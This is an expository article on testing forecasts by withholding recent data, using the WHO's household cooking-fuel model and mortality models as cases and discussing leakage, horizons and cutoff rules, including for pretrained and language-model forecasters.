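# Testing forecasts by withholding the most recent years: how much to hold back, and how to judge predictions of the excluded surveys

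## What it means to hold back recent data, with a case from cooking-fuel surveys

To test a forecasting model on the past, the modeller chooses a date some years back, fits the model only to the data available by then, and compares its predictions with what people observed afterwards. Forecasters call this a holdout test or an out-of-sample test. It is easy to apply to daily temperatures or monthly sales, where new observations arrive on schedule and with little error, but harder to apply to household surveys, which many countries run only every few years and which can disagree with one another even when the conditions they measure have not changed.

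The Global Household Energy Model, which the World Health Organization (WHO) uses to estimate which fuels people cook with, has to handle surveys of this kind. Statisticians at the University of Exeter built it with WHO staff. Stoner, Shaddick and colleagues (2019) described it in a preprint, *Global Household Energy Model*, and Stoner, Shaddick and colleagues (2020) published the final version in a journal under the same title. The WHO attributes about 3.8 million deaths a year to pollution from household cooking, and the United Nations has set a target of universal access to clean cooking by 2030. The model still supplies the cooking figures in *Tracking SDG7* (2026), a yearly report by the International Energy Agency, the WHO and three other bodies, according to which 2.0 billion people still relied mainly on polluting fuels and stoves in 2024.

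### The surveys and the need to forecast

In mid-2019 the WHO's database held a little over 1,100 surveys and censuses, and more than 150 countries had at least one from 1990 to 2017. The average was roughly one survey per country every three years. About half of the surveys lack the number of respondents. Some combine bottled gas with natural gas, and the French word *charbon* can mean either coal or charcoal. Others give only a national figure, but the WHO needs separate urban and rural ones. After dropping unsuitable surveys, Stoner and colleagues had 1,084 to work with.

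In *Household cooking fuel estimates at global and country level*, Stoner, Lewis and colleagues (2021) had two reasons to forecast. Survey data arrive one to two years late, so even an estimate for the current year is a forecast. Policy makers also want a baseline that shows what would happen if existing trends continued, so they can later judge a new policy against it. To provide this baseline, the researchers extended the trends to 2030. On that "business-as-usual" path, 31% of the world's people would still cook mainly with polluting fuels that year.

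The model fits a smooth curve over time for the share of people who mainly use each fuel, separately for urban and rural areas in each country, and forces the shares to add up to 100%. Estimates for countries with few surveys draw on the trends of their region. The model also lets surveys scatter around each curve by an amount that differs between countries, and gives less weight to surveys that look like outliers. Because the method is Bayesian, it produces thousands of plausible curves, each with its own amount of survey scatter.

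### The test and its results

To test the model's forecasts, Stoner and colleagues refitted it to surveys from 2012 and earlier, then used it to predict the surveys from 2013 to 2017. The withheld surveys made up about 22% of the data, or roughly 240 surveys. The researchers gave no reason for withholding five years. For each plausible curve, the computer reads off the fuel shares for the country and year in question and simulates a survey result using that curve's amount of scatter. The simulated results together form the prediction. Stoner and colleagues compared predictions with survey results only for urban and rural values, because a survey's national figure also depends on how many urban households it happens to include, which they were not trying to forecast.

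They plotted observed against predicted shares for six fuels and found no general tendency to predict too high or too low. Some values were far from their predictions, a few of them perhaps because of data entry errors. They also counted how many of the excluded surveys fell inside the model's 95% intervals. The share ranged from 92% to 99% across the twelve combinations of fuel and area, with a simple average of about 96%. They called these values "quite high" and took them as a sign that the uncertainty estimates were reliable. The values for biomass (wood, dung and crop waste), charcoal and coal were all between 96% and 98%, while four of the six values for kerosene, gas and electricity were between 92% and 94%.

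Stoner and colleagues worried that unreasonably wide intervals could produce high coverage, so they inspected plots for individual countries and published the one for Ghana. Such inspection may not be a sufficient safeguard.

The test had no baseline forecast, such as the last survey value carried forward. Armstrong's first principle in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2001) is to compare any proposed method with reasonable alternatives. He cited a study of 98 yearly series of product sales in which a forecast of "no change" was as accurate as any of five other extrapolation methods. Cooking habits change slowly in many countries, so the same could be true of fuel shares, but the published test did not check this.

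### The terms, as they apply to this case

The *cutoff*, or forecast origin, is the date after which no information may enter the model, here the end of 2012. The surveys from before the cutoff are the *training data*, and the later ones, kept back to test the predictions, are the *withheld data*. The *horizon* is the time between the cutoff and the observation that the model predicts. A survey from 2014 has a horizon of two years, and one from 2017 has a horizon of five. The coverage figures above combine all horizons.

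Nobody observes the true share of Ghana's rural households that cook mainly with wood. Surveys measure this *latent value* with error. Limited sample size is probably a minor source of error here. Where the number of respondents is known, it is most often around 10,000, and a random sample of that size would estimate a share of 40% to within about one percentage point 95% of the time. Larger errors can come from a survey that misses part of the country, or from one that groups grass with dung when others group it with crop residues.

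A *predictive distribution* is the set of probabilities that a model assigns to the possible values of an observation outside its training data. Write x for all the fuel shares in the training data, x′ for the shares in a new survey, μ for the latent shares in that country and year, and φ for the amount of survey scatter. The predictive distribution that Stoner and colleagues used is then

p(x′ | x) = ∫∫ p(x′ | μ, φ) p(μ, φ | x) dμ dφ

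The factor p(μ, φ | x) describes how uncertain the latent shares and the scatter remain after the fit. The factor p(x′ | μ, φ) adds the error a survey would have even if we knew both exactly. The simulation described above computes this integral.

The fitted model gives two kinds of interval. A *credible interval* is a range that, under the model, contains the latent value with a stated probability. A *prediction interval* is the equivalent range for a future observation, and it is normally wider because it also allows for measurement error. A withheld survey can directly test only the prediction interval, because the latent value is never observed.

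Writers on this model have not always distinguished prediction intervals from credible intervals. In their 2020 paper, Stoner and colleagues computed coverage from "posterior predictive intervals" and two sentences later called them credible intervals. In their 2021 paper, they used "uncertainty interval" for both, and explained a 95% prediction interval as having a 95% probability of containing "fuel use", which is nearer to the definition of a credible interval. But Tracking SDG7's methods page, *Access to Clean Cooking*, lists the two as separate outputs.

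The *nominal level* of an interval is its stated probability, which is 95% throughout this case. *Coverage* is the share of withheld observations that fall inside the intervals. A coverage of 92% means that 8% of the withheld surveys fell outside, compared with the 5% expected at the nominal level.

### Why a good fit to the training data is weak evidence

Before the forecasting test, Stoner and colleagues ran another check on the full dataset by simulating a replica of every survey in the training data and counting how many real values fell within the 95% intervals. This in-sample coverage was between 96% and 99% for every fuel and area. For kerosene, gas and electricity it was 97% to 99%, compared with 92% to 99% for the withheld surveys.

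The gap is modest, and with a few hundred surveys some of it may be chance, but it is in the expected direction, since a survey used to fit a curve will usually lie near that curve. Each country's curve for each fuel has ten terms in time, about one for every three years, while the average country has only seven or eight surveys. Without smoothness penalties and regional trends to restrain it, a curve that flexible could pass close to nearly every point. High in-sample coverage is poor evidence that they restrain it enough. After the last survey there are no more points to fit, so the forecast depends on assumptions that the in-sample check barely tests.

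Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, gave the problem a precise form. In the usual in-sample check, the modeller picks a measure of misfit d, simulates replicated datasets y_rep from the fitted model, and computes

p = P( d(y_rep) ≥ d(y_obs) | y_obs )

where y_obs is the training data. A value of p near zero means that the real data fit worse than almost anything the model generates. The trouble is that y_obs enters twice, first to produce the distribution of y_rep and then for comparison with it, so the two can be close whether or not the model is correct. Moran and colleagues proposed replacing d(y_obs) with d(y_new), computed on data that had no part in the fit.

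Their first example is a regression with 50 observations and 100 explanatory variables, so the model can easily overfit, meaning that it fits the noise in one particular sample. The prior variance of the coefficients governs how far their estimates may move from zero. When it was small, the estimates were accurate and the model passed both the in-sample check and the check on new data. A large prior variance led to overfitting and poor estimates, yet the model still passed the in-sample check and failed only the check on new data.

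Moran and colleagues also proved, for a class of misfit measures, that the held-out p-value is uniformly distributed in large samples if the model is correct. A modeller who rejects whenever p is below 0.05 will therefore reject a correct model about one time in twenty. The in-sample p-value has no such guarantee, as *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) also notes. Earlier statisticians had proposed recalibrating in-sample p-values, but Moran and colleagues found that this did not fix their failure to detect wrong models.

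A good in-sample result is only weak evidence for a model, but a bad one is useful because a model that cannot reproduce its training data has something wrong with it. Comparing the fitted curves with the surveys in the sample can also expose faulty records, as it did with a 2010 Colombian survey that showed implausibly high gas use.

The proof assumes that old and new observations are independent draws from the same population, but the withheld surveys, from 2013 to 2017, all come from later years, and fuel use was changing. Withholding a random fifth of the surveys from all years would come closer to this assumption. It would probably also be an easier test, since most of the withheld surveys would have neighbours in time on both sides. But it would measure how well the model fills gaps, and the WHO needs to know how well it extends past the end of the data. Armstrong advised forecasters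 to make the test closely resemble the real problem. Ideally, they would issue forecasts and wait for the outcomes. If that takes too long, he recommended holding out later data or, failing that, part of the data from the same period. He also mentioned running a model backwards to "forecast" earlier years. In his trial on sales of photographic goods in 17 countries, six-year backward forecasts were about as accurate as forward ones.

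The econometrician Francis Diebold, who with Roberto Mariano devised a standard test for comparing the accuracy of forecasts, is a prominent critic of held-out tests. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, complained that researchers had turned the test into a way to compare models, although simpler and more compelling procedures do this using the full sample. The objection has some force here, since a withheld survey cannot inform the fit and most countries have few surveys. But Diebold was writing about choosing between models. The WHO's users also need to know whether the 95% intervals of one particular model will contain about 95% of future surveys, and a ranking of models does not answer that. Moran and colleagues make a similar distinction. They write that criteria such as WAIC, which score a model on its training data with an allowance for overfitting,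 can help to select among several models but do not assess whether a single model is adequate.

Later publications rely heavily on the single refit with the cutoff at 2012. In the 2021 paper, Stoner and colleagues cited the refit as validation for predictions up to five years past the end of the data, although they had removed the regional structure from the model. *Tracking SDG7* still refers readers to the 2020 paper for validation, but the model now includes national income per head.

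Withholding more years leaves more surveys to compare with the forecasts and allows longer forecast horizons, but it also leaves fewer surveys for fitting, so the tested model is poorer than the one in use. Even with five years withheld, the average country contributed only one or two surveys to the comparison. Coverage of 92% to 99% could mean that the model forecasts well, or only that its intervals are wide enough to contain almost any result.

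## Which records to remove at the cutoff

Stoner and colleagues withheld the latest cooking-fuel surveys rather than a random fifth of them. In two studies of mortality across many countries, testing the same model both ways gave noticeably different results.

### Random removal and removal of the latest years

*Estimating the Under-Five Mortality Rate Using a Bayesian Hierarchical Time Series Model* (Alkema and Ann, 2011) covers 165 countries. The under-five mortality rate is the number of deaths before age five per 1,000 live births. As with cooking fuels, some countries have long records and others only a few surveys. The model gives each country an average yearly rate of decline and lets the actual rate of decline drift around it. Estimates for countries with few records draw on trends in other countries.

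In the first test, Alkema and Ann left out 20% of each country's observations at random. In the second, they left out everything from the last five years of each country's record. They ran the second test because many countries' last observation was well before 2010, so their "2010 estimates" were projections.

With random removal, 13% of the left-out observations fell outside their 80% prediction intervals and 4% fell outside their 95% intervals. A well-calibrated model would give 20% and 5%, so the intervals seemed somewhat too wide. With the last five years removed, the figures were 19% and 6%, close to the expected values. A modeller who had run only the random test might have narrowed the intervals, making the forecasts overconfident.

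Alkema and Ann also counted how many estimates from the full dataset lay outside the 80% intervals from the reduced one. A low share is good, since users want published estimates to change little as new data arrive. The share was only 3% after random removal, but 18% when the model projected five years ahead.

The second test gave worse results for countries whose latest rate was between 40 and 100 deaths per 1,000 births. In this group, 19% of the left-out observations fell below their 80% intervals, when only 10% should have. In seven of the thirty countries, the full-data estimate for the last year also lay below the earlier 80% interval: Nepal, Tajikistan, Mongolia, Bangladesh, Bolivia, Ghana and Azerbaijan. Mortality there had fallen faster than the model projected, although all seven estimates stayed inside the 95% intervals. The grouping is not quite neutral, because a country's latest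 rate depends partly on how fast it has declined. But all of these countries except Azerbaijan had already stood out in the full data for a fast or accelerating decline, and Alkema and Ann thought the result was to be expected, since projections from past trends cannot include an acceleration that has not happened yet. The random test would probably have missed this, because it left most of the records from the years of faster decline in the training data.

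Alkema, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *A Bayesian approach to the global estimation of maternal mortality*, found a larger difference. In one test they left out about 20% of observations at random, and in another they left out all observations from 2007 onwards. In developing countries the median size of the error was 16.8% of the predicted value in the random test and 31.0% when the latest years were removed. The comparison is a little uneven, because the second figure uses only the most recent observation in each country. With the latest years removed, the median observation was 15.2% above its prediction, compared with 2.3% in the random test, so the model had overestimated the decline in deaths. The 80% intervals contained about 89% of the left-out values in the random test and 81% in the other, so coverage alone would not have revealed a problem in either.

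A simple calculation shows why forecasting is harder than filling gaps. Suppose the latent value follows a random walk, so that each year adds an independent change with variance σ², and suppose error-free surveys arrive every three years. If the modeller removes one survey from the middle of the series, its neighbours are three years away on either side. Given both neighbours, the variance of the missing value is

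(3 × 3) / (3 + 3) × σ² = 1.5σ²

A forecast five years past the last survey has a variance of 5σ², so its typical error is about 1.8 times as large. The difference would be larger in a model like Alkema and Ann's, where the rate of decline also drifts, because an error in the rate accumulates from year to year.

Random removal has a second weakness when one survey supplies several observations. In many mortality surveys, interviewers ask mothers to list all their births and any deaths among their children, and statisticians use the answers to estimate mortality in a series of past years. If a survey misses some deaths, it probably misses them in several of those years. Random removal takes out one year's estimate and leaves the others in the training data, so the model can match the withheld value partly by matching the survey's error. Alkema and Ann wrote that a test should leave out all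 observations from the same survey, but their database's format did not let them automate this.

### Which date counts

A survey record can have at least three dates: the year it describes, the year of the interviews and the year of publication. The first two are nearly the same for a question about a household's main cooking fuel, but they can be twenty years apart for births and deaths.

Liu and Raftery (2018), in *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections*, tested fertility forecasts with a cutoff at 2005. For example, they removed all the rates from a study that ended in 2008 and covered 1988 to 2008, including the rates for years before 2005. Nobody had those earlier rates in 2005, and they share whatever errors affect the later rates from the same study.

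Leakage is information from after the cutoff that reaches the model before the test. The table below shows how it arises for four invented surveys, each with a birth history, when the cutoff is the end of 2005.

| Survey | Interviews | Publication | Years described | Keep rows by year described | Keep rows by interview date | Keep rows by publication date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1998 | 1999 | 1978–1998 | No leak | No leak | No leak |
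| B | 2002 | 2003, corrected in 2010 | 1982–2002 | Corrected figures leak | Corrected figures leak | Corrected figures leak |
| C | 2005 | 2007 | 1985–2005 | All rows leak | All rows leak | Survey removed |
| D | 2008 | 2009 | 1988–2008 | Rows for 1988–2005 leak | Survey removed | Survey removed |

If the modeller splits the data by the year each row describes, 18 of survey D's 21 yearly rows stay in the training data. The model then forecasts the other three rows, for 2006 to 2008, using data from the same interviews. If survey D counts too few births throughout, the training rows pull the fitted curve down towards the withheld rows, which are also too low, and the forecast looks more accurate than it is.

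Survey C is a milder case because it contains nothing about the years after 2005, but a forecaster at the end of 2005 could not have used it. The strict rule is therefore to remove every survey published after the cutoff. If a database does not record publication dates, the interview date is a reasonable substitute, as long as readers understand that the model had fresher data than a real forecaster would have. This was probably true of the cooking-fuel test. Given the usual delay in survey data, the WHO at the end of 2012 would have lacked many of the 2011 and 2012 surveys that Stoner and colleagues used in the refit.

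Groups that make global health estimates currently use something close to removal by interview date. An Alkema Lab software guide shows how to withhold every record whose start date is in or after a chosen year, 2018 in the example, and print the share of the data removed. A survey that began in late 2017 and ended in 2018 would stay in the training data, so borderline cases need checking by hand. Alexander and Alkema (2016), in *Global Estimation of Neonatal Mortality Using a Bayesian Hierarchical Splines Regression Model*, instead removed each country's most recent survey series, to imitate the way new data arrive.

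The cutoff should also be the same date for every country. Alkema and Ann instead set each country's cutoff five years before its last observation. If one country's record ended in 2000, its cutoff was in 1995, but the model could still use other countries' records from after 1995. Those later records probably had little effect on the forecasts, because the model shares only general features between countries, such as the average rate of decline. They could matter more in a model with regional trends, like the 2020 version of the cooking-fuel model, where recent surveys from neighbouring countries would directly affect a forecast.

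### Revisions, covariates and settings

Even after a modeller removes every late survey, later information can still enter through other inputs, such as official estimates that agencies have since revised. Liu and Raftery used the United Nations' fertility estimates as a reference series to estimate how biased each type of survey was. The UN had refined its figures for past years by 2015, but they deliberately used the 2008 revision for their test. They were right to use an older revision, because a test should rely on the version a forecaster would have had. However, the 2008 revision came after the 2005 cutoff and could have included some data from the years in between.

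Old vintages of a dataset can be hard to find. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many financial databases no longer contain the original figures. If someone tests a stock-picking rule on the year 2000 with the corrected earnings, the rule uses information about a scandal that investors had not yet discovered. The only full protection is to save a dated copy of the dataset each time a forecast goes out.

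Covariates, the explanatory variables in a model, cause a similar problem. The maternal mortality model uses national income, the fertility rate and the share of births with a skilled attendant. It also takes numbers of births and deaths from UN and WHO publications dated 2013 and 2014. Alkema and colleagues wrote that removing the data from 2007 onwards gave the estimates that the method would have produced in 2007, but they described removing only the mortality observations. If they kept the other inputs, the model had actual figures for income and births after 2007, which a forecaster in 2007 would have had to predict. Beyond a country's last observation, the model's rate of change moves towards the rate that the covariates imply, so the true forecasting error might be larger than the 31% in their test.

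The WHO's cooking-fuel model now has the same problem, because it includes national income per head. A new test with a cutoff at 2012 should use the income projections that were available in 2012. A test with the actual incomes would still be useful, but it would measure how well the model predicts fuel use when future incomes are already known.

The modeller's own choices can leak information from the withheld surveys, and this leak is the hardest to see. Suppose a team fits the cooking-fuel model with five different smoothness penalties, checks each against the surveys from 2013 to 2017, and keeps the one that does best. The team didn't fit the model to those surveys but did use them to choose it, so some of its success will be luck that does not carry over to later years. The same happens if the team drops a troublesome country or changes a prior after looking at the results.

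The usual remedy is a third period that nobody looks at until the end. With the cooking-fuel data, the team could:

1. fit every candidate model to the surveys from 2007 and earlier;
2. compare the candidates on the surveys from 2008 to 2012 and choose one;
3. refit the chosen model to everything up to 2012 and test it once on the surveys from 2013 to 2017.

If the team changes the model after step 3, the last period has been used to select the model, and a fair test needs newer data. The method also uses up a lot of the data when a country has only seven or eight surveys. It cannot remove what the team already knew, either, since anyone who designed the model in 2019 had probably seen plots of the surveys up to 2017.

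### Models with earlier training on public data

In all the cases so far, the modeller decides what goes into the fit. Pretrained models take away much of that control, because their developers have already trained them on a very large collection of data. A time-series foundation model, for example, is a neural network trained on many series, such as electricity use, road traffic and web visits. It can forecast a new series from its past values with no further fitting. Cutting those past values off at 2012 does not help if the network's training data ran to 2023. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of forecasting with language models, distinguishes this "parametric" leakage from leakage through inputs, and notes that cleaning the test dataset cannot remove the parametric kind.

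Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 such models. Only 6% of the 401 datasets had never been used to train any of the models. One dataset on Australian electricity demand was used to train some models and, as supposedly unseen data, to test others. Overlaps are hard to spot because people rename and rescale datasets when they republish them.

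A model can also benefit from series that merely resemble the test series. In an experiment with public transport data from Madrid, Meyer and colleagues withheld the metro series entirely. The average error for the metro was 439 when the bus, road and train series also stopped at the cutoff, and 248, about 43% lower, when they continued through the test period.

That experiment was close to a worst case, since nearly all the training series moved with the metro. Meyer and colleagues therefore ran a harder one on the stock market crash of early 2020. They trained a small network on 484 series, including seven stock indices but not the S&P 500, and used it to forecast the S&P 500. In one version the seven indices stopped in December 2019, and in the other they continued through 2020. Up to the start of May, the average error was about 217 in the first version and 190 in the second, and the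 second did better in eight of ten runs. After that the two performed almost equally, so the advantage seems to have come from the crash.

These results also apply to survey models. If a vaccine programme cuts child deaths across a region after 2005, recent surveys from one country contain information about its neighbours, so using different cutoffs for different countries is risky. For foundation models, Meyer and colleagues ask that test data be too new to have been in any training set, and that every test observation come after the latest training date of all the models in the comparison.

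In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) compared 13 forecasting methods on data from 2026, after every model had been released. The pretrained models did best in five of seven groups of series. They did worse than Theta, a simple statistical method, on electricity, and on exchange rates no method was distinguishable from a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats past values. Their largest gain was on weekly visits to Wikipedia pages, where the error was 28% lower than that of the best classical method. Wikipedia visits up to late 2023 made up most of the training data of TimesFM, one of the model families. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the pretrained models against each other, TimesFM was ahead of a rival family by 0.53 ranks on Wikipedia and 0.09 elsewhere.

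A later test period ensures that a model has not memorised the answers, but it does not make the subject unfamiliar. Whether this is a flaw depends on the use. Familiarity helps someone forecasting Wikipedia visits, who has no reason to remove it, but someone forecasting fuel surveys in West Africa should not expect the same gain. The effect is modest, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi present it as an association without a proven cause.

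Other researchers try to detect the overlap directly. *TSFMAudit* (2026) describes a method that trains a model a little further on a dataset, then uses how fast its error falls and how much its parameters move to judge whether the dataset may have been in its original training data. The evaluation covered six models and 187 datasets. This method can reveal a reused dataset, but it would find nothing in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's test, where the data were new and only the subject was familiar.

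### Language models as forecasters

People also ask language models for forecasts, usually for the probability that an event will happen by a given date. Testing the models on past events is quick, but Paleka and colleagues found several ways for the answers to leak.

The choice of questions can give away the answers. Suppose that in 2021 someone asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a test in 2025 that includes only settled questions can include this one only if the answer is no. Anyone could deduce the answers in this way to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and at least 10% in another. In a third set, generated from news articles, even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly by using shortcuts in the questions. The remedy is to use only questions for which every possible answer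 could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

Web search can also leak later information into forecasting systems that search for news, even with a filter that excludes pages after the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. The ranking seemed to reflect later events, even if the pages were old. Paleka and colleagues suggest searching a fixed archive with reliable dates or using an older search method, though the results may be worse.

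The training cutoffs that developers publish are not reliable either. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that month. They could not rule out that this was a good guess, because newspapers had already discussed the visit in October. They recommend leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff or, more safely, using only events after the model's release.

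A common check for memorised answers is to see whether a model's scores drop after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that this check can fail badly. They scored five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised an answer. When they split the questions by date, four of the five still did significantly better on the older half, probably because a model is legitimately better informed about the months just after its cutoff than about later ones. They also proved that scores alone cannot separate this effect from leakage, however many questions there are.

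They then worked out how much a partial leak helps. Let P be the probability that a model would honestly give to an event, and let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The Brier score is (P − Y)², so lower is better. If leaked information moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from P to Y, the remaining error is (1 − w)(P − Y), and the score improves by

(P − Y)² − (1 − w)²(P − Y)² = w(2 − w)(P − Y)²

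With w = 0.5, the improvement is 75% of what full memorisation would give. The formula also implies that leakage helps most on questions where the forecast without leakage would be far off, and those questions should best distinguish a good forecaster.

To check this, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of the same language model on the same amount of text. One copy received documents that stated the outcomes of 988 questions, and the other received the same documents with the outcomes removed. For questions with no documents, the two copies scored about the same. With 64 documents per question, the first copy's Brier score was better by 0.063 on average, by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions, and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula fitted most groups well but overestimated the gain on the hardest questions.

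The proposed remedy is to use an outside reference. One option is to look for a sudden jump in scores exactly at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. Another is to subtract the change over the same period in a comparable model that could not have seen the answers. With these methods, the apparent leakage in five models was no longer significant. The one clear detection was a jump of 0.078 at the cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, relative to forecasts that earlier models in the same family had made in real time. It is based on only 60 questions on one side of the cutoff. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) more simply recommends using only test tasks from after a model's knowledge cutoff.

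All of this is difficult when data are sparse. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), on language models that interpret central-bank statements, reports that a single year has too few mixed outcomes to show whether a model remembers individual quarters. Household surveys are even sparser, and they arrive late. The cooking-fuel test had only about 48 a year for the whole world. To test a pretrained model only on surveys from after the model's release, the WHO would have to wait several years for a test as large as the cooking-fuel test.

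## How many years to withhold

Withholding more years gives a longer, larger test, but makes the tested model less like the one in use. The best number to withhold depends mainly on how far ahead the real forecasts go, but a small dataset may not allow a test that long.

### The trade-off in the cooking-fuel data

About 150 countries ran an average of 0.3 cooking-fuel surveys a year each, or roughly 45 surveys a year worldwide. The 1,100 or so surveys from 1990 to 2017 average about 39 a year, but the last five years had about 48 a year. A constant 45 is close enough for planning, and the table below uses it for tests of three lengths.

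| Years withheld | Cutoff | Surveys tested | Surveys left for training | Surveys at each one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | End of 2015 | 90 | 1,010 | 45 |
| 5 | End of 2012 | 225 | 875 | 45 |
| 10 | End of 2007 | 450 | 650 | 45 |

The last column is the same in every row because each year after the cutoff supplies surveys at only one horizon. Withholding ten years instead of five doubles the number of tested surveys but adds none at horizons of one to five years. A five-year test has 225 surveys, but only about 45 are at the five-year horizon, all from 2017. If the model's 95% intervals are correct, about two of those 45 should fall outside them. The average horizon in the test is three years, so a single coverage figure for all 225 surveys is a poor guide to forecasts five years ahead.

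The cost to the model also rises quickly. With ten years withheld, the average country has about four surveys for training instead of seven. Suppose one country ran a survey every three years from 1990 to 2017, and its share of wood users fell in a straight line. If the survey errors are independent and have standard deviation σ, the standard error of the estimated yearly decline is

SE = σ / (3 × √(n(n² − 1)/12))

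where n is the number of surveys in the fit. The full record has ten surveys. Withholding two years leaves nine, and the standard error rises by 17%. Withholding five years leaves eight and raises it by 40%. With ten years withheld, only six surveys remain and the standard error is 2.2 times as large. A hierarchical model would lose less, because it also draws on trends in neighbouring countries, although the same cutoff shortens their records too. Some of the error in a long test therefore comes from the missing data, and the model in use would probably do better at the same horizon.

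Withholding recent years can remove some countries from the test. Susmann and Alkema (2024), in *Flexible modeling of demographic transition processes with a Bayesian hierarchical B-splines model*, used a United Nations database of surveys on contraceptive use that had 34 observations for Indonesia and just one for each of 23 areas. An area with one survey can help to train a model or to test it, but not both. Their results exclude countries with no observation before the cutoff. Alkema and Ann required at least four training observations per country in their child-mortality tests. Removing 20% of the data at random excluded only North Korea, but removing the last five years also excluded Grenada, Liechtenstein, Montserrat and Somalia.

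Such exclusions are sensible when a model has almost no data, but they probably make the forecasts look more accurate than they are, since forecasts are likely to be worst in the countries with the fewest data. A hierarchical model can still forecast for those countries from regional patterns. If the published estimates will include those countries, the modeller should test their forecasts too and report the results separately.

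### Matching the horizon to the use

Armstrong's advice to make a test resemble the real problem applies to the horizon too. For survey data, the horizon of a real forecast is the age of the latest data plus the number of years projected beyond the present. In mid-2019, when the latest cooking-fuel surveys were from 2017, the horizon was two years for an estimate for 2019 and 13 years for a projection to 2030.

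A 13-year test would need a cutoff at the end of 2004. At 45 surveys a year, it would withhold about 585 surveys and leave 515 for training, less than half the data. The five-year test by Stoner and colleagues is good evidence about estimates for the current year and a few years beyond, but weak evidence about a projection made in 2019 for 2030. The gap is now smaller because, with the usual delay, the latest surveys at the end of 2026 are probably from 2024 or 2025, only five or six years before 2030.

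Some users need only a short-horizon forecast, such as a nowcast, which estimates the present from older data. Mahler, Castañeda Aguilar and Newhouse (2022), in *Nowcasting Global Poverty*, compared methods of nowcasting poverty by testing them on withheld poverty rates that countries had already measured. One simple method scales incomes or spending in the last survey by a fraction of the growth in national income per head since then. It did nearly as well as statistical-learning models. A ten-year test would have been little help in choosing between these methods, because poverty nowcasts usually have to cover only the time since the last survey.

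The time between the last survey and the cutoff differs between countries, so the horizon measured from the cutoff can be misleading. If a country runs a survey exactly every three years, its latest survey is on average a year and a half old at the cutoff. If surveys arrive at random at a rate of 0.3 a year, the average age is more than three years. A forecast for five years after the cutoff may thus extend a country's own record by seven or eight years. Modellers should record the horizon from the cutoff and the horizon from the country's last survey, since forecast errors may depend more on the second.

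When there are too few surveys at the horizon that matters, modellers can compare forecasts with later estimates instead. *Bayesian Statistical Modeling in Action for Estimation and Forecasting* (2025) describes such a test of the Family Planning Estimation Tool, a model for contraceptive use in low- and middle-income countries. The modellers excluded all surveys from 2020 onwards, forecast 2024, and compared the forecast with the 2024 estimate from the full dataset. Each country can then supply one comparison at a horizon of exactly five years, whether or not it ran a survey in 2024.

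This method's weakness is that the same model produces both the old forecast and the new estimate. In a country with no survey since 2020, the new estimate for 2024 will be almost the same as the old forecast, and the small difference shows only that there was no new evidence. The modellers also compared their forecasts with the withheld surveys, which avoids this problem. They expected a close match only for surveys with small errors.

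### Rules for setting the cutoff

Modellers use several rules to decide which recent records to withhold. The table below applies four of them to three invented countries. Country P has surveys from 1995, 2000, 2005, 2010, 2014 and 2016. Country Q has surveys from 1996 and 2006, and country R has a single survey from 2013.

| Rule | Withheld in P | Withheld in Q | Withheld in R |
|---|---|---|---|
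| Calendar cutoff at the end of 2012 | 2014, 2016 | None | 2013, leaving no training data |
| Latest 20% of all surveys | 2014, 2016 | None | None |
| Last five years of each country's record | 2014, 2016 | 2006 | 2013, leaving no training data |
| Latest survey of each country | 2016 | 2006 | 2013, leaving no training data |

A *calendar cutoff* is closest to the position of a real forecaster, who has all the data up to one date and none after it. It also makes results easy to group by horizon. Its drawback is that it leaves out countries like Q, which have no recent surveys and are often the ones whose current estimates depend most on forecasting. Stoner and colleagues used a calendar cutoff, as did Susmann and Alkema.

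Withholding a *share of the data* is common advice for single series with regular observations, such as monthly sales. The statistician Rob Hyndman suggests holding out roughly the latest 20% of observations, according to *Rob Hyndman on measuring forecast accuracy* (2016), a post on the SAS blog. The test period should also be at least as long as the longest forecast needed, which means at least 12 months for forecasts a year ahead. The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* gives the same advice, and adds that the share depends on the length of the sample and how far ahead the forecasts go.

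The two parts of this advice can conflict. The 22% that Stoner and colleagues withheld is close to the usual share, and a fifth of 28 years is between five and six years. But testing the projection from 2017 to 2030 would have required withholding more than half of the surveys. SAS acknowledges in its post that forecasters often have too little history for the recommended test. Then it is better to run a shorter test and say that the longer forecasts are untested than to assume that 20% is enough.

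Another drawback of withholding a share of the pooled data is that countries with many records largely determine the cutoff date, as the table shows for country P. Alkema and colleagues set out to withhold about the latest 20% of their maternal mortality data, which meant everything from 2007 onwards. Of their 2,216 observations, 82% were annual records from systems that register deaths, so the date depended mainly on countries with such systems, although the forecasts were most needed in countries that rely on occasional surveys. Once the date was fixed, however, the test worked like any other calendar cutoff.

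Alkema and Ann withheld the *last five years of each country's record*. This rule allows the test to include countries whose surveys stopped long ago. It also greatly reduces the shortage of surveys at long horizons, because the last observation in every country lies exactly five years past that country's cutoff. For cooking fuels, it could give up to 150 surveys at the five-year horizon instead of 45. The drawback is that using a different cutoff in each country may cause leakage.

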